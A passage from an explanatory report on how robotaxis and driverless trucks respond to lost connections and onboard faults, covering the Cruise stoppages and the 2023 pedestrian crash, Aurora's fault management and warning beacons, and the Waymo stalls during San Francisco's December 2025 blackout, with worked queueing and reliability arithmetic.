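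That last step needs a working connection. The May 2022 outage that stopped the cars also left staff unable to call the riders and disabled the system for moving stopped cars out of the way.

There is still a reasonable case for stopping. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that erring on the side of caution when a car was unsure of the safest path was integral to its efforts to prevent collisions. A car that has lost contact may still handle the road ahead, but it cannot receive updates about closed streets, its passengers cannot use it to call for help, and the company cannot order it to stop after discovering a dangerous software defect. A designer who cannot rule out these situations may prefer that the car stop and turn on its hazard lights.

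Federal investigators found some support for this view. NHTSA examined two problems with Cruise cars, braking hard and becoming immobilized. When it closed the investigation in 2024, NHTSA reported that none of the immobilizations it had reviewed led to a crash or an injury. In its review of hard braking, it concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

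However, a count of crashes misses much of the harm a stopped car can do. When it opened the investigation, NHTSA (2022) listed passengers getting out in a traffic lane, other drivers swerving into oncoming traffic or bike lanes, and ambulances and fire engines arriving late, a delay that crash data do not record. Cruise's first paid service also ran only at night and at no more than 30 mph, so the record provides little evidence about stopping on a fast road.

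NHTSA concluded that the risk from a stopped car depends heavily on where it stands and whether others can see it. Over a quarter of the Cruise incidents reported to the city with a known location were in intersections or crosswalks. These reports cover errors of all kinds, including many unrelated to the network connection. The city also wrote that Cruise cars frequently stopped diagonally, blocking more than one lane.

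By March 2023, GM and Cruise were describing a less abrupt rule to NHTSA. An Origin that lost its connection would keep driving up to a limit, redacted in the public version of the document, unless it needed a call to customer support or remote assistance. Such a rule prevents a short gap in coverage from stopping a car that needs no outside help. It does not help a car that needs assistance, a need that arises often on a Friday night in a crowded neighborhood. After the August stoppage, Cruise added that a car with network trouble would try to pull off the road. Pulling over can itself be dangerous, for example after a collision, according to a NHTSA (2023) recall notice that followed the Cruise crash of October 2023.

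### From one failure to many blocked lanes

A rule that is sensible for one car can work badly for a fleet. Suppose a company has 60 cars, and each stops for 20 minutes once every 100 hours because of some fault of its own. The average number of cars standing in the street at any moment is

60 × (1/3 hour ÷ 100 hours) = 0.2.

If 60 cars each stop for 20 minutes every 100 hours because of their own separate faults, usually none are stopped at a given moment, and ten at once would practically never happen. If instead the cars have no faults of their own but the server fails for 20 minutes every 100 hours, all 60 stop together. Each car spends as much time stopped as before, so a safety analysis of one car at a time would show no difference, but the city would have 60 obstructions at once.

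They also take much longer to clear. If the company has four crews and each needs 15 minutes per car, including the trip there, a single stopped car is gone in 15 minutes. Sixty cars take

60 × 15 minutes ÷ 4 = 225 minutes,

or almost four hours, and that assumes the crews do not get stuck in the traffic jam. Police cannot always help. During the August 2023 stoppages an officer managed to drive one Cruise car out of the way but could not get control of the others, and the street had to close, according to Fortune (2023). San Francisco warned NHTSA that the Origin would be slower to remove because it had no controls for a human to use.

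GM and Cruise told NHTSA in March 2023 that, after technical and operational changes, they had seen no cluster on the scale of June 2022. The City and County of San Francisco responded with its own records of incidents involving several Cruise cars. Its table lists 28 such incidents between September 2022 and June 2023, although the accompanying text gives the number as 21. Most involved only two cars, but incidents on May 11 and May 12, 2023, involved eight or more. On May 16, three cars blocked the way in and out of a fire station. The table doesn't list causes, so it is unclear how many of these cars had lost their connection.

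If every car loses the server at the same moment and can drive on for the same limited time, they will all still stop together, a little later. The extra time helps only if each car uses it to get off the road, by finishing its trip, taking no new passengers and finding a legal place to park. The company would also have to keep the cars from all heading to the same place.

### Extra links and the failures they share

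The other approach is to make lost contact rarer. GM and Cruise told NHTSA that the Origin would carry SIM cards from all three major US phone companies. After the North Beach stoppage, Peskin said Cruise was considering a private phone network for its San Francisco cars, according to Autobody News' *Cruise Explains Driverless Robotaxi Traffic Fiasco in San Francisco*. The trade site SemiWiki suggested that regulators might soon require a satellite link, citing a 24-hour outage in July 2022 that cut off all wireless services, including emergency calls, at the Canadian carrier Rogers. A car with a second carrier's SIM card could have stayed connected through that outage.

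How much a second link helps depends on whether the two fail for separate reasons. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for

1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time,

which is about 53 minutes a year for a car that never leaves service. Now suppose a tenth of each link's failures come from something that also takes out the other, such as a power cut that silences both companies' masts. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared part is a tenth of 1%, or 0.1%. Each link also fails on its own for the remaining 0.9% of the time, so the total is

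0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%,

or about nine and a half hours a year. That is eleven times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. A third link that is vulnerable to the same events would barely help, because the 0.1% would remain. An engineer who wants to improve on it has to find a link that fails for different reasons.

A festival crowd is an example of a common cause, since it includes customers of every phone company. If the cars in San Francisco had the same three SIM cards as the planned Origin, the crowd could have slowed all three networks at once. A private network would avoid competition from the crowd's phones, but a blackout could still shut it down if it drew power from the same grid. A satellite link doesn't depend on local masts, but it needs a fairly clear view of the sky, which tall buildings and tunnels block.

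If the server was down in June 2022, none of these links would have helped, because they would all have led to the same server. A second server in another place would remedy that, but if both ran the same software, one bug could stop them both.

### What aircraft do when they lose contact

No link is perfectly reliable, so operators of unmanned aircraft decide before takeoff what the aircraft will do if it loses contact. Military drones may fly themselves to a safe area or land, as Cummings points out in the Axios article. In a typical plan, the aircraft climbs to a set height, flies to an agreed point and circles there while it tries to restore the link. If that fails, it flies to a chosen landing site. Air traffic controllers who know the plan can keep other aircraft out of the way.

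Aviation developed such plans partly because an airplane cannot stop in midair. Stopping is always an easy default for car designers, even where it causes trouble.

A good plan is also harder to write for a busy street. An aircraft can usually climb away from obstacles, but a car has to share its lane with people who do not know its plan. The parking space the company chose in the morning may have a delivery van in it by the afternoon. A car that circles the block while it waits for a signal adds to the traffic and may run into the problem it needed help with. If a server fails, dozens of cars begin their plans at once, with no controller to keep them apart.

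Some of the method could still apply. While the link works, the company could keep sending each car its own short list of places to stop along its route. The car would need to check with its own sensors that a place was free, and have a second choice if it was not. This would have suited a car that was driving normally when the server failed in June 2022, but not one in North Beach that was already hemmed in by pedestrians and other robotaxis.

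### What companies said in 2026

According to their 2026 letters to Senator Markey, Nuro and Motional still stop their vehicles after a total loss of connection, much as Cruise's cars stopped in 2022. Zoox says its ADS can operate without remote staff, but Zoox could still program the car to stop when it loses its connection.

Where a car stops matters to a city, and it matters more as fleets grow. Nuro's "safe state" could mean a parking space or a traffic lane. Waymo has more than 3,000 cars in six US cities, about fifty times the number that stopped in San Francisco in June 2022. If a fleet that size relied on one server and its cars stopped in traffic lanes whenever the server failed, no plausible number of field crews could clear the streets quickly.

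## Handling a fault on board: driverless trucks and the Cruise crash of October 2023

A vehicle that loses its connection may otherwise work perfectly, but when part of the vehicle fails, the ADS must first determine what the vehicle can still do, often within seconds. Remote staff can rarely help that quickly, even over a good link. Long-distance trucks are a clear example because they travel at highway speed, can weigh 36 tonnes when loaded, and cross regions where there may be no signal for miles.

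Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025). Three weeks later, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck maker Paccar. It has since extended its routes to El Paso and Phoenix. By October 2026, its trucks were hauling freight with nobody behind the wheel, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

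### One lost sensor, step by step

Aurora uses the word "fault" for any impairment of the truck or its driving system, such as a blocked camera, a blown tire or an anomaly in the code. A program called the Fault Management System checks for faults and selects the response. In June 2022 the company began testing it on public highways in Texas, with two human operators in each truck. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes one of these tests.

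An operator cut off the data from the front center lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Every component constantly reports the results of its own health checks, so the software immediately detected the missing data and traced the problem to that sensor. It assessed what the truck could still do and determined that continuing to drive normally without this lidar could pose a critical safety risk. It therefore turned on the hazard lights, slowed the truck and searched for a wide enough shoulder, where it pulled over and stopped. For a less serious fault, it could have continued at a lower speed.

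The operator confirmed that the maneuver had succeeded and drove the truck back onto the highway. In a driverless truck, the software has to make this last check too, confirming that both the cab and the trailer are clear of the lane, the brakes are holding and the warning lights are on. If the trailer still sticks out into traffic, the maneuver has failed even though the truck has stopped.

According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the software matches each failed check to a predetermined response and takes the state of the whole truck into account before it acts. Fixed responses are fast, and engineers can test them beforehand. In 2022 Aurora's trucks completed dozens of tests with artificial faults every day. Combinations of faults are harder to cover. If the software monitors 200 items, there are 200 single failures to test but 19,900 possible pairs. A response that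 suits each fault alone may also be wrong when both occur together.

A sensor that stops sending data is also easy to detect. Dirt on a lens reduces the quality of the data gradually, so Aurora's software continuously estimates how far and how well each sensor can detect objects. Nozzles clean the lens with air and washer fluid, and if that is not enough, the truck slows down or pulls over. The hardest case is a sensor that sends clear but wrong data, perhaps because a stone has knocked it out of alignment. The sensor's own health check may not detect the problem. The software can detect it only by comparing the data with another sensor's, or with predictions based on the map and the truck's own movement.

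None of these steps needs a network connection. Aurora's *Prioritizing Safety* also describes a real fault, a burst tire, which the truck recognized before stopping on the shoulder. This is the company's own account of one success, so it is weak evidence of how often the maneuver works, but it does show the steps working outside a staged test.

### Why one brake system is not enough

A driver whose power steering fails can usually still turn the wheel with some effort. A driverless truck has nobody to do that, so its designers have to provide a second way to steer. Aurora lists redundant steering, braking, computing, communication, power management and energy storage. If one unit fails, another is supposed to keep the function available.

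Having two units helps only if the software can determine which one is working correctly. If two computers calculate different steering angles, the disagreement reveals a fault but does not identify the faulty computer. Designers can add a third computer and have the vehicle follow the majority, or give each computer internal checks that shut it down when it makes an error. They also have to guard against common-cause failures, such as a single broken power cable that stops both steering motors. Aurora separates its backups and says the risk of such a failure is very small.

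Engineers classify systems by how they behave after a fault. Brettin and colleagues adopt definitions from an earlier taxonomy, in which a fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a defined condition without unreasonable risk. A fail-degraded system continues to perform its function less well, also without unreasonable risk. A system that can do neither is fail-unsafe.

A truck shows the difference between fail-safe and fail-degraded responses. If a fault appears at the terminal before departure, the software can refuse to start the trip, which is a fail-safe response. At 75 mph, the steering has to be fail-degraded, which means it must keep working until the truck has stopped, perhaps turning the wheels more slowly on one motor. The truck as a whole can then be fail-safe only because some of its parts are fail-degraded. Truck air brakes use a simpler design in which springs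 apply the brakes if the air escapes, but the truck then stops wherever it happens to be.

Degraded operation usually means driving more slowly, and the distance the remaining sensors can cover determines how slowly. The truck must be able to stop within that distance, which is

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. Suppose a loaded truck reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s². From 75 mph, or 33.5 m/s, it needs about 204 m. Aurora says its long-range lidar detects objects more than 450 m away, so an undamaged truck has plenty of room. If a fault leaves it with sensors that are reliable only up to 100 m, it must slow to about 52 mph. On a wet road that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the limit falls to about 43 mph.

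Slowing down creates a different risk, because a truck traveling 30 mph below the speed of traffic is an obstacle. Degraded operation is therefore more useful for reaching the next exit than for completing a trip of several hundred miles. Also, after one of two braking systems has failed, a second failure could leave the truck unable to stop, which is a reason to end the trip even if the truck still brakes normally.

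### Where to stop

Minimal risk maneuvers differ mainly in where the vehicle stops, and the better places are harder for a damaged vehicle to reach. The ISO 23793-1 standard covers the two simplest maneuvers, the straight stop and the stop within the lane. Aurora's trucks also stop on the shoulder and at places off the highway.

| Where the vehicle stops | What must still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
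| Straight ahead | Brakes | The vehicle leaves its lane on a bend |
| In its lane | Brakes, steering and a way to locate the lane | It blocks traffic, and a following driver may hit it |
| On the shoulder | All of these, plus sensors that cover the traffic beside and behind it and can judge the width of the shoulder | It stands close to fast traffic |
| Off the highway | All of these, plus a map, a reliable position and the ability to drive for several more minutes | Another part may fail on the way |

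The ADS must be able to switch to a simpler maneuver if something else breaks. If a truck's steering begins to fail while it is heading for an exit, it may have to stop on the shoulder instead, and if it can no longer change lanes safely, it has to stop in its lane. How hard it should brake then depends partly on how closely another vehicle is following, as it does for a remotely driven car.

Aurora tries to avoid stopping on the shoulders of busy freeways. According to its safety report, the truck drives, if possible, to a "preferred pullover", a place the company has selected on a frontage road just off the highway. Traffic is less likely to hit the truck there, and a recovery crew can reach it more easily. Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, also prefers its trucks to keep driving in a degraded mode to a truck stop or an exit ramp, but in safety-critical situations they pull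 over at the side of the road.

A rough calculation explains this preference. Suppose the nearest good place is 6 km away and the damaged truck can drive at 80 km/h. It will get there in four and a half minutes. If it stops on the shoulder instead and a crew needs two hours to arrive, it stands beside fast traffic for 120 minutes. Ignoring the small risk at the good place, driving on is safer unless each minute of driving with the fault is more than

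120 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 27

times as dangerous as a minute on the shoulder. A truck that has lost one of several overlapping sensors could well be under that limit, whereas a truck with failing brakes probably is not.

A good stopping place matters more when the truck has also lost its connection, because its last known position could be many miles back. If the crew takes four hours to find the truck, the limit in the example doubles to about 53. The truck can store its preferred pullovers on board and choose among them without a signal, but it has to check on arrival that nobody else has parked there.

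A stopped truck may need the connection again before it can resume its route. If the fault disappears before the truck reaches its pullover, the truck continues along its route. If the fault disappears after the truck has stopped, the truck may return to the route when a remote specialist clears it, according to Aurora's report. Software released in December 2022 could merge from the shoulder back onto the highway by itself, according to Aurora's *Capability spotlight* on the second stage of fault management. Under the clearance rule, however, a truck in an area without coverage would have to wait for the signal to return or for a crew to arrive, even if its fault had disappeared. The rule can delay the truck, but it gives a person the chance to consider whether an intermittent fault has really gone away.

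Tandon and colleagues studied badly placed stops using reports of incidents in which automated vehicles' fallback behavior obstructed traffic or caused related problems. According to *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, their preprint shows that a vehicle that stops improperly can lead to unsafe interactions with others. Incident reports are useful for identifying the kinds of trouble a stopped vehicle can cause, but they are a poor guide to how often a maneuver goes wrong, because a truck that pulls onto a frontage road without trouble seldom prompts a report. To compare stopping places, a researcher would also need to know how many stops at each kind of place were uneventful and how long the vehicles stood there.

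### Warning traffic without a driver

Other drivers need to notice a stopped truck in time, but a driverless truck has nobody to put out warning triangles. US rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway or its shoulder to switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices, normally three reflective triangles. One goes about 10 feet from the truck toward approaching traffic, another about 100 feet away in the same direction, and the third about 100 feet away in the opposite direction. The placement is different if the truck stops near a curve or the crest of a hill.

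The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, rejected Aurora's first request for an exemption in December 2024, citing a lack of monitoring controls. The agency allowed the company to use warning lights on the cab under a temporary waiver from October 2025, and granted a five-year exemption on October 7, 2026 (Land Line, *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*, 2026). Other companies that operate Level 4 trucks can also use the exemption after notifying the agency.

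Instead of triangles, these trucks may use flashing amber beacons high on the cab, visible from in front and behind. Under the main conditions listed in The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026), the beacons must come on as soon as possible and no later than five minutes after the stop, the ordinary hazard lights must keep flashing, and the company must report within five days any crash that happens when the beacons should be on. The beacons also need a redundant power source, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor* (2026). This matters because an electrical fault may have stopped the truck.

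The evidence on how drivers react to the beacons is stronger than the evidence on crashes. Studies that FMCSA reviewed found that motorists started braking or changing lanes farther from a truck with beacons than from one with triangles, and that at night they passed the truck with beacons more slowly. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption From Aurora* (2026), Aurora had submitted two studies from 2022 with its application. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute did one with funding from Waymo, and Aurora wrote the other. Both companies had an interest in the result, though that does not make the measurements wrong.

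Aurora also reported that in the first three months of its waiver, its 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, the beacons worked without a fault, and nobody hit a stopped truck. But the beacons were on for only about ten hours in total. Even if trucks with their beacons on were struck once every ten hours on average, there would be a 37% chance of no crash in that time. The record therefore suggests that the lights are reliable in ordinary use, but it provides almost no evidence about crash risk.

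The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a truckers' organization that publishes Land Line, objected that the beacons may be useless if the truck lies on its side or the lights fail. FMCSA replied that triangles also fall over, and that a driver may put them in the wrong place or be too badly hurt to set them up. FMCSA had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles.

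In 2023, the association had raised the harder problem of trucks stopped within 500 feet of a curve. A person can walk back and place a triangle where approaching drivers will see it before the curve, but a beacon stays with the truck. A driverless truck can avoid stopping just past a curve if its map shows the curve and the fault leaves it enough time, but a sudden failure can force it to stop there.

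A van driver who works in areas where Aurora operates has challenged the earlier waivers in court. On October 5, 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the current waiver while it considers his case, and that same day he asked the court to reconsider.

The beacons still work when the link is down because they need neither a network nor a person, but getting help may require both. Aurora tells police and fire crews that amber lights flashing alternately on the sensor pods above the side mirrors mean the truck is immobilized and safe to approach. They can then find documents in a lockbox on the truck and call a support number. Without coverage, the lights still work and the documents are still available, but an officer may have to drive some distance to make the call.

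### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, had no fault like the sensor failure that started the trouble in the Texas test, when a sensor stopped sending data. The engineering firm Exponent analyzed the crash for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with its state regulator, and identified no hardware or software failure as a source of the accident. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from Exponent's report and the accompanying report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

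The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

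| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it; the car is traveling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The car sends steering and braking commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
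| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at speeds of up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped before hitting her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Its software had tracked both her and the Nissan, and almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for that possibility, and the car kept accelerating.

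The software classified the crash as a light side impact. A car that can still drive should usually clear the lane after such an impact, so pulling over was a reasonable response to that classification. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent traced the decision to errors about where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. If the software had classified the crash correctly, it would have kept the car stationary.

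According to Koopman, the software misjudged the type of impact because it relied on tracking data recorded just before the collision, when it was identifying the woman only intermittently and the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but did not recognize them as part of a person or track them. A routine health check would not have revealed this failure, because the sensors and computers were working.

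The software also treated the failure to find a person as a sufficient reason to move. After a collision, moving with someone underneath may kill them, while staying put unnecessarily blocks a lane. If dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking the lane until help arrives, moving is justified only when the chance that someone is underneath is less than 1 in 100,000. A car that has just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian right in front of it cannot rule out a person with that much confidence, so it should stay where it is unless it has positive evidence that the space underneath is clear.

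The degraded mode prevented a worse outcome. The woman's trapped body made a front wheel spin, which the software classified as a problem with the car's ability to move. It stopped the car without ever detecting her. Otherwise the maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet. A simple check on the wheels helped where the more complicated analysis of the collision had failed, because it did not need to identify the cause of the resistance. The Cruise car took another three seconds to come to rest, but a designer could make any unexplained resistance after a collision trigger an immediate stop.

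The radio link was working. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. It had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping, so no human could have advised it in time. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again. Under that rule, it would have sent a request and stood still until someone answered. If the link had failed, it would have stayed in the lane with its hazard lights on, which would have been much safer for the woman under it.

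On a highway, staying put after a collision carries a greater risk, because fast traffic may hit the stopped vehicle. Aurora's trucks notify a remote specialist when they detect a collision and immobilize themselves once they have stopped. This rules out the kind of second movement that injured the woman in San Francisco. It could also leave a truck standing in a traffic lane after a minor collision, so the truck has to select a stopping place before it immobilizes itself. At that point it relies on its onboard system to identify what it has hit, as the Cruise car did.

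Cruise recalled its driverless cars in November 2023 and changed the collision detection software so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one. The recall did not address the software's failure to anticipate that a pedestrian standing in the next lane might end up in front of the car.

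## Waymo and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

When traffic lights went dark across much of San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo robotaxis blocked streets because they waited at intersections for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross. The radio link and Waymo's servers seem to have mostly kept working, but the company received more confirmation requests than its staff could answer in time. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in the same city in 2023, by contrast, had moved again without waiting for a human.

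### From the first dark signals to the suspension of service

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission describe what followed. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions at the end of January. Two weeks later, the city's transportation agency responded in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

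| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to their depot because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline for first responders |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests climb well above their usual number |
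| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call the hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo car that is blocking Grant Avenue completely, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
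| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the car in the ambulance's way |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about automated vehicles than at any other time that day |

The stopped car delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers also handled about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

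Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. Waymo also said that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing in March, misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

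More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and at most 64 ended another way. This matches the count from a Waymo spokesperson, who told KQED that Waymo crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The city, however, documented at least four cars moved by first responders and believes there were more.

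The 96% figure does not measure how long the cars stood still. A car that blocked a lane for three minutes and one that blocked it for half an hour count the same if both eventually drove away. Waymo treats the duration and location of the stops as confidential, so the city cannot check how many of them mattered. The city's own records are incomplete because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. They list 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a bus or streetcar, in one case for 41 minutes. The city admits that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout.

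Waymo and the city also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, told the March hearing that problems started almost immediately. Both may be right, because a few early stops, even one outside the burning substation, would barely affect fleet-wide statistics.

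### Why the cars waited

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But cars sometimes sent a confirmation request before crossing, and according to Waymo's filing, a car waits until remote assistance has dealt with such a request.

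In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) of a January hearing, Waymo's lawyer Jack Stoddard explained that early in its deployment the company chose, out of caution, to bias its cars toward asking a human for confirmation. The rule had worked in smaller outages. A wait of a few seconds at one intersection does little harm, and the human may notice something the software has missed.

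The same rule works badly when hundreds of cars need an answer during the same hour. Suppose 70 remote assistants each take 30 seconds per request. Together they answer

70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute.

If 200 arrive each minute, 60 of them are left over. After half an hour,

60 × 30 = 1,800 requests

are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits

1,800 ÷ 140 ≈ 13 minutes.

At 130 requests a minute, the same staff would keep up. The delay also lasts longer than the surge. If arrivals fell to 100 a minute, the staff would shorten the queue by only 40 requests a minute and need another 45 minutes to clear it. This may help explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars finishing trips or heading for a depot also had to cross dark intersections after the suspension.

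The illustration shows how a queue grows, but its numbers cannot match the actual evening. A waiting car does not reach the next dark signal, so it sends no request from there. If each of the 829 cars had one open request, the queue could not exceed 829, and 70 assistants working at the illustration's pace would clear it in about six minutes. Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings also suggests fewer requests than in the illustration. Even if half of the crossings happened in a single hour and each produced one request, only about 58 would have arrived per minute.

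Either Waymo had much less spare capacity than 140 answers a minute, or something besides the queue delayed the cars. Limited capacity is plausible because the same staff also served Waymo's other cities, and a crowded intersection without signals may take longer than 30 seconds to assess. If 20 assistants were free and each request took one minute, a queue of 300 cars would take 15 minutes to clear.

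In February 2026, Waymo put the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time at about 70. KQED reported that Waymo "employs" 70, but keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes almost 300 employees working 40-hour weeks. The 70 include the team that responds to collisions, so not all of them are normally available to answer questions about traffic lights.

Waymo has given no staff figure for December 20, when its fleet was somewhat smaller. At the March hearing Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company can add assistants as demand rises. Its representatives would not say how many the company had added since the blackout. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, they also declined to give the ratio of staff to cars or a date for increasing capacity.

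The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers the second car in a line first, that car still cannot move, and conditions at the intersection may have changed by the time the first car gets its answer. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are poor, and that they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Software that treated the line as one problem would send the front car's request to an assistant first.

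### Cellular trouble or too few people

Axios reported in December that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Waymo declined at the time to explain why its cars had stood still for so long. In all its later accounts, Waymo blamed the backlog of requests. When the commission asked what had caused the stoppages, Waymo did not mention phone service in its written answer.

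Waymo has an interest in how people understand the event, but other facts support its explanation. A car without a signal cannot send a request, so lost coverage cannot explain the surge of requests Waymo received from 5 p.m. The company was able to direct its cars to pull over and park, which would have been impossible if most had been out of contact. Dispatchers also waited on hold for Waymo's hotline, which does not depend on the cars' modems. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge had delayed its answers to both the hotline and the cars.

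Poor coverage may still have made matters worse. Phone masts often have batteries that last only a few hours, so the signal can deteriorate as a blackout continues. That would explain the timing of the evening's trouble just as well as a growing queue does. A weak signal could also have lengthened the queue by slowing the video that assistants need to answer requests.

Smith also raised the possibility that the assistants reached the cars but the software rejected their advice. Nobody has shown that this happened on December 20, though Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car.

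On the public evidence, a shortage of available staff is the best explanation for most of the delays, but how much the phone network contributed is unknown. Waymo's logs could settle the question because, for each long stop, they should show whether the car's heartbeat signal continued, when the request reached the company and when somebody answered it.

### Who should have seen it coming

Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

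The arithmetic of queues supports his view, since every trip Waymo accepted after 5 p.m. could send another car to a dark intersection. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo replied that it did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to bring riders safely to their destinations. PG&E had also been too optimistic about when power would return. These are good reasons to finish trips already under way, but they do not explain why Waymo continued to accept new ones.

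Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, disputed that the blackout was unusual, saying California loses power all the time. Waymo described it as a novel challenge. From smaller outages, the company knew that its cars would send queries to staff about dark traffic signals, but it had not experienced an outage that lasted for hours and affected so many cars. It could have calculated the effect beforehand from the sizes of its fleet and staff.

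In a Reuters article carried by Cyprus Mail, Cummings called on the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. In the queue illustration, 100 assistants instead of 70 would have kept up with 200 requests a minute. But the extra 30 would have little to do on most days and would be useless if the phone network failed.

Koopman and Cummings both want companies to meet further requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman warned that thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake. The city similarly asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with local agencies. Two weeks before the city's filing, Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address. Waymo was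 more apologetic at the March hearing, where Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, acknowledged that the company had not performed well, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Smith questions the car's classification. He considers an ADS Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he argues that Level 3 may be the better label. That label fits awkwardly because Waymo's cars have no fallback-ready user. His underlying point is harder to dismiss, since a car that stands in an intersection until someone answers is relying on a person who may be busy to solve part of the problem. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) makes the related argument that regulators should ask whether the robotaxi and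 its remote assistant are acceptably safe as a combination.

### Crossing without an answer

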